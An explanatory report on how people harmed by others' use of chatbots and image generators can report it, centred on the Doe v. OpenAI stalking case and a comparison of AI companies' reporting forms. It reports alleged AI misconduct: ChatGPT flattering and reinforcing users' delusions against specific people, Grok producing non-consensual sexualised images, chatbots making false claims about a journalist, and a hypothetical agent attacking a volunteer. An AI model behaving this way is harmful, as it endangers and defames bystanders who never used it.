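# How people harmed by other people's use of AI can report it, and whether developers act

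## Who is harmed by AI systems they do not use, and what must a report contain?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt, which is a request written by the user. The best known are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. An affected non-user, or bystander, is someone harmed or endangered by such a system while another person operates or prompts it, for example a woman whose photograph a stranger has turned into a fake nude. Bystanders may never have had an account with the company behind the system, and often don't know which company it is. To report the harm, they have to find someone who can act on it and give them enough information to do so.

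### Users, developers, deployers and everyone else

A developer builds the model (the trained program underneath the product) and often runs the chatbot as well. A deployer is a company or person that offers or runs a service built on a developer's model. Someone who types prompts at home is a user. The EU's AI Act also excludes people who use an AI system privately from its definition of a deployer, and *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows the Act in coding 9,001 AI incidents. Other sources use the word differently. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of records built largely from news reports, lists James Florence, a Massachusetts man who pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, as the deployer of a system developed by two chatbot websites. The difference matters in law because a duty that falls on deployers doesn't apply to a private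 individual using a chatbot.

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 publicly reported incidents by who was harmed. Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system directly or on purpose. This category also includes whole communities and society at large, so it covers more than bystanders. Malicious use, in which somebody sets out to harm others with the system, contributed to 198 of the incidents, more than any other cause they coded.

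That majority may partly reflect which stories newspapers choose to print. Li and colleagues warn that deepfakes, realistic fabricated pictures or recordings of real people, are probably over-reported. They also cite an earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, the vast majority of which harmed the person using the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which also covers all kinds of AI, found harm to the public in 39% of the AI Incident Database's records, to users in 35% and to vulnerable people in 34%, with overlaps between the groups. Bystanders are clearly a large share of the recorded victims, and probably the majority with generative AI. Nobody knows the true proportion, and companies add little to the record. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, they found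 that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them.

### Flaw, incident, hazard, vulnerability

Reporting forms use these four words for different things, and a bystander who picks the wrong one may send the report to the wrong team. The definitions here come from *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form.

A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to breach a written or unwritten policy on the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. It is the broadest term, and a flaw need not have hurt anyone yet. An *incident* is an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. *Hazard* and *vulnerability* both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers tend to say hazard, while security professionals say vulnerability.

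Grok shows how a flaw, a hazard and an incident are related. A tool that will digitally undress a real person in a photograph on request has a flaw, and it is a hazard even before anyone asks. Once it produces such an image, there is an incident. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI news, labels the case an incident because the images directly harm the rights and dignity of the people in them.

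Bystanders nearly always report an incident, and the developer then has to work out whether a flaw in the system contributed to it. The answer is sometimes arguable. For example, a chatbot that corrects the grammar of a threatening letter may be doing what it does for every other letter.

### The kinds of harm

**Harassment with generated text.** For 16 years, Florence targeted women he knew. He programmed at least three chatbots with one woman's name, image and personal details, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025). The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* quotes an allegation that one chatbot could give out a victim's real home address and add "Why don't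 you come over?" Harassers can also use generated documents. In a pending California lawsuit, the plaintiff says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026).

**Sexual images of real people.** From late December 2025, X users sent Grok's account large numbers of requests to undress or pose the women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The OECD entry gives about 3 million and calls them all non-consensual, but the evidence does not establish that. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the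 campaign group behind the estimate did not look at the prompts, so its count includes images of invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones. Individual cases involving real people are easier to identify. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) describes a suit by three teenagers in Tennessee, one of whom says that abusers worked from her school yearbook and homecoming photos.

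**Chatbots may make false or damaging statements about a person** without any malicious user being involved. Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, wrote in 2023 about a disturbing conversation with Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. *AI Gossip* (2025) recounts how chatbots later produced hostile assessments of him, including an accusation that people were not making, that he had manipulated Sydney. Roose learned of these assessments only when others told him.

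Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the man accused of the Florida State University shooting on which gun and ammunition to use, and on where and at what time of day he would find the most potential victims. The shooting killed two people and wounded six. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says the chatbot gave factual answers that anyone could find on the internet. If OpenAI is right, this was an incident that involved little flaw in the chatbot.

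An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending emails or publishing posts with little supervision, could harm a stranger. For example, an agent set up to contribute to software projects could publish a post attacking a volunteer who rejected its work. The volunteer might not be able to find out who operates the agent in order to complain to them.

A chatbot can also harm a bystander by changing how its user sees them. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic systems, ones that flatter and agree, left users more certain that they were right and less willing to repair conflicts with other people. The other person in the conflict may find the user colder or angrier but sees nothing that looks like AI output. A far more serious allegation concerns Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut whose son killed her and then himself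 in August 2025. Her estate alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had spent months confirming his delusion that she was spying on him. The publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of killing her, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025).

### The information problem

When the user works through a company's own service, the company has the account, the conversation logs and the record of which model version answered. The bystander has only what reached them, such as a message, a file or a voicemail, and perhaps a name or an email address. A report has to connect the bystander's evidence to the company's records at three points.

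*Was AI involved?* The person harmed may not know. According to the lawsuit, Adams had no idea that her son's chatbot was describing her as a threat. The public details of those conversations come from videos he had posted on YouTube. James Gates, a North Carolina man who is suing OpenAI, began to suspect his wife of poisoning him when he found a handwritten list of substances and doses. According to the complaint described in Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI* (2026), the instructions "clear all convos" and "log out of chat GPT" were at the top of the list. Without it, he might have had no reason to think of a chatbot. (Prosecutors dropped the attempted-murder case against his wife in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, so the plot remains an allegation.) Even people who have the material may not be able to tell whether AI made it. Federal prosecutors had searched Florence's home and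 won a guilty plea, and their announcement still describes his fake pictures as "AI-generated or photoshopped".

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location to fix a problem. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. A person who has received a defamatory letter knows none of this. A victim who finds a chatbot posing as her can name the website, but the model it runs on may belong to someone else. For sexual images, the developer may have no log to consult. In every case where Li and colleagues could identify the "nudify" tool, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, which people can download and run on their own computers.

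A report must help the developer find the account that was used. Someone who took part in a conversation can often supply a link or session identifier that lets the developer retrieve it from the logs. A bystander has neither, and can offer only the sender's name, email address or phone number, which may not match any account. Florence used 62 accounts, services that disguise a user's location, and foreign email providers that ignore US legal process, so any identifier his victims supplied could easily have failed to match. The Grok images were an exception because users sent their requests to the chatbot's public account, so a woman who came across such an exchange could copy the request, the picture and the requester's username.

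Each of the three gaps makes the others worse. The logs would prove the claim, but the company has to believe the claim before it looks for them. It also has reasons not to show them to a stranger, because they are another person's private conversations and a stalker could pose as a victim to read them or to get someone else banned. Adams's estate says that OpenAI declined to hand over her son's full chat history even after both she and her son had died.

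A workable report from a bystander therefore has to substitute what they have for what the recipient would like.

| What the recipient needs | Who normally holds it | What a bystander can give instead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that AI was involved | User and company | The message or file as it arrived, and any mention of a chatbot by the sender |
| Product, model and version | Company | A product name if known, otherwise "unknown" |
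| The account | Company | Every name, address, number and username the sender has used |
| The conversation | User and company | Exact wording and dates that staff could search for |
| The harm and the danger | Bystander | What happened, who is at risk, how soon, and any police report |

The last row covers what the bystander knows better than the company. For example, a log may contain a woman's name but no sign that the user has been to her house. If a form requires the information in the other rows and leaves little space for this row, bystanders have to supply details they don't have.

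Sexual images of children need separate handling because possessing or sending them can be a crime, even as evidence. The form that Longpre and colleagues designed therefore stops the submission and directs the reporter to specialised authorities.

### What the person reporting may want

Any reporting route, whether a company's form, a regulator or a court, should be judged by which of five results it can deliver. The results require different evidence, so a bystander who lacks the evidence for one may still have enough for another.

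Account action is a warning, restriction, suspension or ban applied to one user. A developer can take it only after finding the user's account. OpenAI says it banned the user in the Gates case and gave information to the police. A ban doesn't stop a user from opening another account or moving to another company's chatbot, and it can't help someone in Roose's position, where no user set out to do harm.

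A report asking for content to be removed must say where the image or text appears, and often needs little else. The host can take down a fake nude without knowing which program made it. For many victims, removal matters more than punishment. Florence is in prison, but strangers who found the material he posted still send his victims harassing and threatening messages.

When violence is possible, the bystander urgently needs a warning or protection. They may want the company to tell them what it knows or to alert the police. If the only sign of danger is in the company's logs, as the Adams suit alleges, the person at risk can't file a report, and any warning or protection depends on the company noticing the danger itself.

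A model fix changes the model or its safeguards for every user. The developer needs to reproduce the behaviour, so a report must identify the system and preferably include the prompt, but it need not name the person responsible. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited Grok's editing of existing images to paying users, which left the abuse available for a fee, and five days later X restricted the use of Grok to undress real people in images, as Engadget reported. Such a change protects people from future abuse but does not remove pictures already in circulation.

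Some people want a public record of what happened, or compensation. A credible account of events can be enough for a record, but compensation usually requires proof that the system contributed to the harm, and for that the bystander again needs the logs. Adams's estate is asking a California court for money and for an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards in ChatGPT.

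## What happened when a stalking victim reported a ChatGPT user?

The California woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write fake clinical reports about her did report him to OpenAI, and much of the correspondence is now public. She is suing the company under the name Jane Doe. Most of the detail comes from the *Complaint* (2026) that her lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in San Francisco. Its best evidence is a series of emails, including some from OpenAI, which Doe has because the man kept blind-copying her on his messages to the company. She didn't have his chat logs when she sued, so her claims about what ChatGPT told him rest on the documents he sent her, his own descriptions and the changes she saw in him.

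### A ban that lasted one day

The man, whom Doe's lawyers call "the user", is a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. After months of heavy ChatGPT use, he believed he had found a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. When Doe urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, he emailed back that ChatGPT rated him a "level 10 in sanity". He also had ChatGPT write reports assessing her. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%, and another cited a clinical referencing style that doesn't exist. Doe's lawyers say he produced and circulated dozens of these reports.

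On 28 August 2025 OpenAI emailed him that it was deactivating his account for activity it categorised as "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed at once. The company refused the appeal the same day, after what it called a careful review, and told him it would not consider another. On 29 August it wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access, apologised for the inconvenience and let him back in. Doe's lawyers quote all these emails.

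None of the quoted emails explains what he had typed to trigger the flag or why OpenAI reversed its decision overnight. Doe's lawyers allege that a human member of the safety team made the second decision after reviewing an account that contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But Doe knows those titles from a screenshot he sent her around 25 September, four weeks after the reversal. Elsewhere in the complaint, her lawyers cite the same titles as evidence that he got worse after regaining access to ChatGPT. The conversations may already have existed when the account was reviewed in August, but the screenshot doesn't prove that.

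The title "Fetal suffocation calculation" may also be less sinister than it sounds. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who discusses the exhibits in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, thinks it probably refers to the user's theory that a mother's sleep apnea deprives her fetus of oxygen, and not to a plan to suffocate anyone. He calls this guesswork, but the user's list of files includes one titled "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea", which supports it. The weapons flag could conceivably have been a similar misreading, in which case OpenAI was right to withdraw it. Volokh offers no innocent reading of another title, "Violence list expansion".

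OpenAI had restored the user's access but not his paid Pro subscription. Over the next few days he wrote repeatedly to the company's Trust and Safety team, which deals with misuse, demanding the subscription back and a "monetary credit". One of the emails linked to a ChatGPT report that scored Doe under her full name. On 31 August, OpenAI told him to check that he was logged into the correct account and to send a screen recording if the problem continued. He replied that this was "a matter of life or death" and that he was writing 215 scientific papers, too fast to read them. Doe's lawyers argue that anyone reading these messages would have seen that he was unwell and fixated on her. That is plausible if somebody opened the link, but OpenAI's reply seems more likely to have come from someone handling a subscription problem, who may never have clicked on it.

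### Doe's notice of 13 November

On 13 November 2025 the user sent OpenAI an email headed "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY", about supposed falsehoods in the medical literature on breathing, and blind-copied Doe. Later that day Doe forwarded it to the same two addresses, for Trust and Safety and customer support. She added an abuse notice, a message telling a company that a particular user is harming someone with its service.

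Doe gave the man's name and email address and described him as "my ex-boyfriend and stalker". She wrote that he had been using ChatGPT to humiliate her for seven months. Her main example was a "psychological analysis and scoring system" that rated her 31.2 out of 120, which he had sent to her family, friends, business associates and managers, and to his own family. She thought ChatGPT made the stalking worse because it let him produce far more material than he could have written himself, and because the documents looked authoritative, which confirmed his delusions and made him more extreme and unpredictable. She reported severe distress and anxiety attacks, asked OpenAI to ban him permanently, and offered to talk immediately and send more documents.

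Most bystanders would struggle to give a company as much information as Doe did. She could show that AI was involved, name the product and identify a user who had written to the same inboxes that day. However, the passages her lawyers quote don't mention the August ban, which she had learned of from the copied emails, or the chat titles, which she hadn't yet noticed. They don't mention a threat of violence either, and the explicit threats described in the complaint all came later. An employee sorting reports by urgency would have read about a serious case of harassment by a man who seemed mentally ill, but not about a stated plan to hurt Doe.

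A support agent who signed as "Jomar" replied the next day. The agent called the report "extremely serious and troubling", said that OpenAI prohibits using its services for harassment or stalking, and told Doe that the company was carefully reviewing what she had sent. The email included no surname or contact details, and Doe says she heard nothing more. Her lawyers allege in the complaint that OpenAI "did nothing", though Doe could not have known whether it did. They repeat the phrase in the introduction to Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), but in its statement of facts they write, more carefully, that OpenAI took no action "she could see". They also state there that the account stayed active and unrestricted until they intervened in April 2026. If so, the review did not lead to a ban, though OpenAI may have looked at the account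 and decided against one.

As far as the filings show, Doe reported the user to OpenAI once before her lawyers became involved. She is sometimes said to have warned the company several times. OECD's *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says OpenAI failed to act "despite repeated warnings", and her own lawyers refer to "repeated warnings" in their application. The confusion probably comes from a passage in the complaint that counts three "signals" OpenAI had received: its own automated flag, the user's emails to the safety team, and Doe's notice. A single report from her makes OpenAI look less callous, but the company may still have failed to connect three pieces of information about the same man.

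### Threats, arrest and release

On 15 November, two days after the notice, the user left Doe a voicemail accusing her of harming young people. He left another on 30 December, saying he was checking whether she was alive. The next day he warned her that she had little time to avoid prison or to walk away "with your legs intact". According to the complaint, he also had ChatGPT convert a message into Base64, a common way of encoding data as text. The message said that Doe had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. He sent it to her and members of her family and told them to paste it into any AI to decode it. On 6 January 2026 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?"

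Police arrested him less than two weeks later, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. He also faced a separate warrant for misdemeanour electronic harassment and stalking. Doe's lawyers argue that the arrest proves the August ban was justified. The arrest does suggest that he was dangerous, but the lawyers cite nothing that connects the bomb threats to what he typed into ChatGPT, so the flag may still have been a mistake.

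A court found him incompetent to stand trial and ordered him into a mental health facility. The state failed to move him there from jail in time, and on 8 April 2026 the criminal court dismissed the charges and ordered his release. Doe's lawyers told Volokh that the man contacted her immediately after his release and that she now had armed security (*Why the Pseudonymity in Doe v. OpenAI?*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). One of them told the San Francisco Standard that the man had threatened her since his release and that OpenAI could provide information about his location and plans, according to Dupré's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*.

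### The lawsuit and the order of 13 April

Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI's lawyers on the day of the release order and sued on 9 April. On 10 April they applied for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts only until the court can hold a fuller hearing. By then, OpenAI had agreed to suspend the man's accounts "pending a full review". Judge Harold Kahn heard the application on 13 April and granted part of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

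| What Doe asked for | What OpenAI had offered | What the judge reportedly ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Block the user from ChatGPT and all other OpenAI products | Suspension of his accounts | Accounts to stay suspended until a hearing on 6 May |
| Make sure he has not opened new accounts | Some steps to prevent new ones | Nothing reported |
| Tell Doe if he tries to use ChatGPT | No commitment | Nothing reported |
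| Warn other potential victims and the police if he appears to be a threat | No commitment | Nothing reported |
| Preserve his chat logs and give them to Doe | No commitment to hand them over | Copies to Doe's lawyers by 17 April |

OpenAI had already suspended the accounts, so the first order mainly stopped the company from restoring them again, as it had in August. The order on the logs gave Doe something she had been unable to get by reporting the man or through her lawyers' requests. Her lawyers wanted the logs so that she could work out what he was planning, decide what protection she needed, and support her dealings with the police and her request for a further protective order.

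An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that the company was reviewing the lawsuit and that, "with current information", it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts. The statement also described improvements in how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, but did not address Doe's notice. Bloomberg later reported OpenAI's position that it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. Doe's lawyers say OpenAI offered to suspend it on 9 April. OpenAI's support desk had acknowledged Doe's report on 14 November, so the claim that the company was first informed on 8 April makes sense only if "the situation" means the man's release, or if the support desk never told the people who decide on bans.

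It is unclear what happened at the hearing on 6 May. A 27 May page on the law firm's site (Edelson PC, 2026) describes the case but gives no result, and there appears to be no published report of the hearing or of any later ruling. OpenAI and Microsoft face a coordinated group of lawsuits over suicide and self-harm before another San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, who approved the plaintiffs' leadership team in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). It is also unclear whether Doe's case has joined that group.

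### The free-speech objection

OpenAI was willing to suspend the user but objected to a court ordering it to. Its lawyers relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. According to Volokh, whose research assistant listened to the hearing, the lawyers argued that barring a person from ChatGPT for every purpose is also too broad, because the man might want to use it to look something up. As far as Volokh could tell, the judge did not discuss the user's rights.

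Volokh agrees that the order raises serious problems under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to limit speech. OpenAI can ban whomever it likes because it is a private company, but a court is part of the government, and its order to cut someone off restricts that person's ability to create speech. Volokh asks whether a court could also order Google to close a person's Gmail account because he had used it to commit crimes. Before the hearing, he had pointed out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026) that Doe's lawyers had not addressed the issue in their application.

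Volokh is particularly concerned that the man who would lose his access was not a party to the case, and so was not there to dispute the allegations or defend his rights. OpenAI raised the point for him, but it had little reason to fight hard for a customer it had just suspended. Volokh accepts that courts can restrict the speech of people they jail or commit, and that an emergency order might be justifiable where a court has found that someone committed a crime and is seriously mentally unwell. In this case, a court had found the man incompetent to stand trial, but the criminal charges had been dismissed without a conviction.

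*Packingham* is only partly comparable. The North Carolina law applied to a whole class of people for as long as they remained on the register, and it covered many websites. Judge Kahn's order covered one man's accounts with one company for about three weeks. That makes the order easier to defend, but the objection that he had no hearing still stands. OpenAI could have avoided these issues in November by banning him under its own rules, without involving a court.

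### Where the report could have changed the outcome

Doe's notice first had to reach someone with the authority to act on it. She wrote to both Trust and Safety and support, but only support answered. The filings do not show whether the safety team saw her message. A later section covers how OpenAI reviews reports.

Anyone at OpenAI who looked up the email address Doe supplied should have been able to find the August ban, the reversal and the emails with the link to the report about her. They could also have read the man's chats, which she could not. OpenAI's usage policies already prohibited harassment, defamation and scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits, so the company could have banned him for the reports about Doe even if the weapons flag had been a complete mistake. This was probably OpenAI's best opportunity to act, because Doe had given it a separate reason to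 do so and told it what to look for.

A ban in mid-November would have come about six weeks before the threat to her legs and the encoded message. It would have made the fake reports harder to produce and might have weakened the delusions behind them. But he didn't need a chatbot to leave voicemails or send texts, and he might have found a way around the ban. He had also treated the August ban as a false accusation, and a second one might have made him angrier with Doe if he had guessed that her report had led to it.

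If the review had found plans to hurt someone, OpenAI could have warned Doe or contacted the police. The public does not know whether the logs contained such plans. Her lawyers believe the company gave prosecutors no help, and they suggest that the logs could have kept the man in custody. That seems doubtful. He was freed because the state missed a deadline for moving him, and more evidence would not have fixed that.

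OpenAI could also have given Doe a case number and a named contact. When the threats became explicit on 31 December, she had information that would have made her report far more urgent, but after six weeks of silence from OpenAI, she had little reason to think anyone would read it.

Finally, the notice described how ChatGPT would give a named private person a clinical-looking score based only on what an ex-partner said about them. OpenAI's staff could have tried to reproduce this behaviour, and changing it would have helped other people in Doe's position. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model he allegedly used, in February 2026, but the filings don't connect that decision to her report.

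## Which reporting routes do AI companies offer to non-users?

Doe sent her notice to the two OpenAI addresses her former boyfriend had been writing to. Most bystanders don't have such addresses and have to start from the companies' public pages. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, the companion-chatbot company Character.AI and the French developer Mistral AI all take reports of some kind. None seems to have a form meant for someone whom a user is harassing with generated text. Their most accessible forms deal with sexual images, and many of the others are designed for people who can open the conversation or link to it.

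### General forms

Anyone can use OpenAI's *Report Content*, an undated web form, to report illegal content and breaches of the company's usage policies. People don't need to sign in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* OpenAI announced a public form of this kind when it launched its video generator, Sora, according to a letter from Chan Park, its head of US and Canada policy, posted on Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website. That origin may be why the company asks for the content's web address, which published videos have but private chats don't.

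OpenAI asks for links only "where available", so a report without one can presumably go through. It asks anyone who thinks the content is illegal to explain why in detail and, if possible, name the law. OpenAI warns that it may not be able to act without enough information. The person reporting should then get a message confirming receipt, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which OpenAI answered only one of 20 reports within two weeks.

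OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the reporter what it decided, but it says it will notify the "content owner" if it acts on a policy violation. Users need to know why they have lost access, partly so that they can appeal. Under this policy, however, a stalker could learn the outcome of a report while his victim hears nothing. Although OpenAI treats the report itself as confidential, a man who sent a document to three people could easily guess who complained.

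OpenAI's forms for particular countries have narrower wording. The form for complaining that OpenAI is breaking the UK's Online Safety Act is for "a UK user", and the Australian version is for "a user that resides in Australia". Both forms concern OpenAI's own compliance with the law, so even a British user would be complaining about OpenAI, not the person harassing her. The EU brought ChatGPT under stricter rules in August 2026, as Schumacher reported in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026). In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, updated that October, OpenAI invites "a user" to report illegal content and gives users a support chat and a phone number, 1-888-GPT-0090. This may just be loose drafting, and OpenAI doesn't say that it rejects reports from other people. Still, a woman who has never used ChatGPT could reasonably conclude that these forms are not for her.

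Anthropic explicitly accepts reports from non-users. Its undated *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* allows a "member of the public" to report content that another user shares publicly or that the person receives "in a Claude output". A document sent by email doesn't clearly fit either category, because the sender never made it public and "in a Claude output" most naturally describes an answer on the reader's own screen. Anthropic also offers a form for requesting the removal or restriction of content that breaks its usage policy or local law. This form is probably the best fit for a bystander.

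For safety issues, Anthropic asks people to email "enough detail for us to replicate the issue". Engineers need that detail to fix a model, but staff can warn or ban a user without it. Anthropic doesn't explain this difference, so someone reporting a stalker may think she doesn't have enough evidence. She may also hesitate if she reads that Anthropic can stop processing notices from users who often submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. That rule shouldn't affect a person with real documents to report, and Anthropic says it gives a warning first.

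Mistral, whose chatbot is called Le Chat, has a single form for content that is illegal or breaks its terms, and the form requires a link. Microsoft, on an undated page about digital safety, asks people to report "something you saw or experienced on a Microsoft service". Someone who receives text from Microsoft's chatbot on paper has not seen or experienced it on a Microsoft service, but could perhaps report the email if the same text came from an Outlook address. An early 2025 version of Microsoft's *Abuse Report* had a category for AI problems such as safety, fairness and privacy, but Microsoft called it "URL - Responsible AI", which suggests that these reports also began with a web address.

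### Forms for images and likenesses

Non-users have the clearest route when the harm is a sexual image. The Take It Down Act, a US law on such images, came into force in May 2026. The FTC, the US consumer regulator, asks people to report any platform that makes them open an account to request removal. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), dated the same month, offers a web form to people without an account. The form covers real and generated images of identifiable people, including images in Grok conversations. xAI promises to remove images that break its rules within 48 hours of a valid request and to tell the person the outcome.

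An image that Grok posts on X must be reported through a different form. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, states that X's own terms cover Grok on X. (SpaceXSI is the current name of xAI's consumer service.) X's *US Take It Down Act* sets the same 48-hour limit and also promises to report the outcome, but X describes its form for people without an account as being for people in the US. A victim therefore has to work out whether the image came from the Grok app or from X before choosing a form.

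Neither form covers harassment in text. SpaceXSI's terms allow it to suspend a user who could cause harm to "anyone else", which includes bystanders, and they set out how a suspended user can appeal. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, tells people to email the support team about other serious problems with Grok.

Microsoft revised its global form for reporting intimate images in May 2026. Victims or their representatives can report both real and AI-generated pictures, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery*. Meta has report links beside photos and videos posted on Meta AI and on Vibes, its video-sharing app, and a more detailed form for privacy violations. It is stricter than Microsoft about who may report. A parent can request removal for a child under 13, but for a child aged 13 to 17, Meta acts on a parent's report only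 if the teenager is mentally or physically unable to make it.

Google has an undated complaint form for people who believe that another user generated or altered their likeness with its AI tools. Unusually, the form asks for the file and makes the link optional, so people can report a picture that someone received privately. Google also says, unusually, that it may block or restrict the account of the user who made the picture, which many stalking victims want. An automated system checks whether Google's AI created the file, so complainants don't have to prove it.

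To use Google's form, a victim must be an adult, sign in with a personal Google account, give her full legal name and take a selfie to show that she is the person in the picture. The selfie makes it harder for a stalker to pose as the victim. Google confirms that it has received the complaint but says that it cannot give updates on the investigation. The form accepts images and videos but not audio files, so people cannot use it to report audio recordings that clone their voice.

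### Buttons inside the product

Most chatbots have a report button beside each answer. In ChatGPT, a user taps the thumbs-down icon under a message, then "Select an issue" and "Safety or Legal concern", according to an OpenAI guide from mid-2026. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes similar buttons in the Gemini chatbot. Users must sign in to give feedback, and Google collects the conversation and any uploaded files with it. When someone reports a Gemini response in Google's office software, Google also receives the emails and documents that Gemini used as context.

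Report buttons inside a chatbot automatically send the company details that a non-user's report usually lacks, but only the person using the chatbot can press them. If a harasser emails the chatbot's text to his victim, she sees an ordinary email and can't use the button to report the conversation that produced it.

Someone harmed by a ChatGPT conversation can report it without an account if the user sent it as a shared link. The link opens a web page showing the conversation, where OpenAI provides an option to report the whole conversation. If the user pastes the same words into an email, the victim loses this option, although the harm is the same. OpenAI seems to have designed the process mainly for shared links. Its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes human reports about ChatGPT in terms of someone sharing a chat.

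A report button can also help a woman who finds a public chatbot posing as her, as in the Florence case. Character.AI users can create characters and let other people talk to them, according to eSafety's *Character.AI*. The company bans harassment and the impersonation of private individuals, and warns that it may permanently ban users or report them to the police in serious cases, according to a May 2026 capture in *Character.AI Community Guidelines* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. A copy of eSafety's guide held by an Australian school, St Thomas Belconnen, lists tools for flagging messages, group chats and characters, so the woman could flag the character itself. If a stranger had a private conversation with it and sent her a transcript, she would again have nothing to flag. It is also unclear whether she would need an account. Character.AI's safety centre mentions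 reporting but doesn't explain how it works or how long a response takes, according to a July 2026 capture in ConductAtlas' *Reporting Mechanism Reference*.

### The routes compared

In the table, "not stated" means the company does not commit to a practice on the page, though it may still follow it. Several of the pages have no date, or only a relative one such as Mistral's "Updated yesterday".

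| Route | Date of page | Account needed? | Link requested? | Category for harassment by another user? | Receipt confirmed? | Reporter told the result? | Reported user told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: general form | None shown | No | Where available | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Yes, if OpenAI acts |
| Anthropic: content forms | None shown | Not stated, but open to the public | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
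| Google: likeness complaint | None shown | Yes | Optional, but a file is required | No, likeness only | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Meta: photos and videos on Meta AI and Vibes | Relative date only | Not stated | Report link beside the post | No, privacy only | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI: intimate images | May 2026 | No | Yes in the app, otherwise not stated | No, intimate images only | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
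| Microsoft: Report a Concern | May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Character.AI: flags in the product | July 2026 (archived copy) | Not stated | No, the user flags the item itself | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mistral AI: general form | Relative date only | Not stated, but name and email required | Yes, required | Not stated; "harmful speech" is close | Not stated | Possibly | Not stated |

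Of the companies listed, only xAI promises to tell people the outcome of their reports, and only for intimate images. OpenAI might confirm that it received a report of harassment by text, but none of the companies promises the victim a decision.

### A psychological report that arrives as a PDF

Suppose a woman who has never used a chatbot gets an email from her former partner with a PDF headed "Psychological Assessment". It gives her full name, scores her honesty at 22 out of 100 and recommends that her employer keep her away from clients. He has also sent it to her employer. He says in his covering note that "the AI" wrote it but doesn't say which one, so she tries the AI companies one at a time.

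She starts with OpenAI's general form. She leaves the link field blank because the PDF is in her inbox. She can use the space for additional information to give her former partner's name and email address, the date and the most distinctive sentences. OpenAI's instructions mention links and written explanations but not attachments, so she may have to paste in the text. She has to explain why the document is illegal, which depends on whether it counts as harassment or defamation where she lives. Finally, she must declare that her report is truthful, accurate and complete. She can honestly say that she received the document, but she doesn't know that ChatGPT wrote it, so she should describe that as a suspicion. She can probably submit the report, but whether it achieves anything depends on someone at OpenAI using the name and email address to look for an account.

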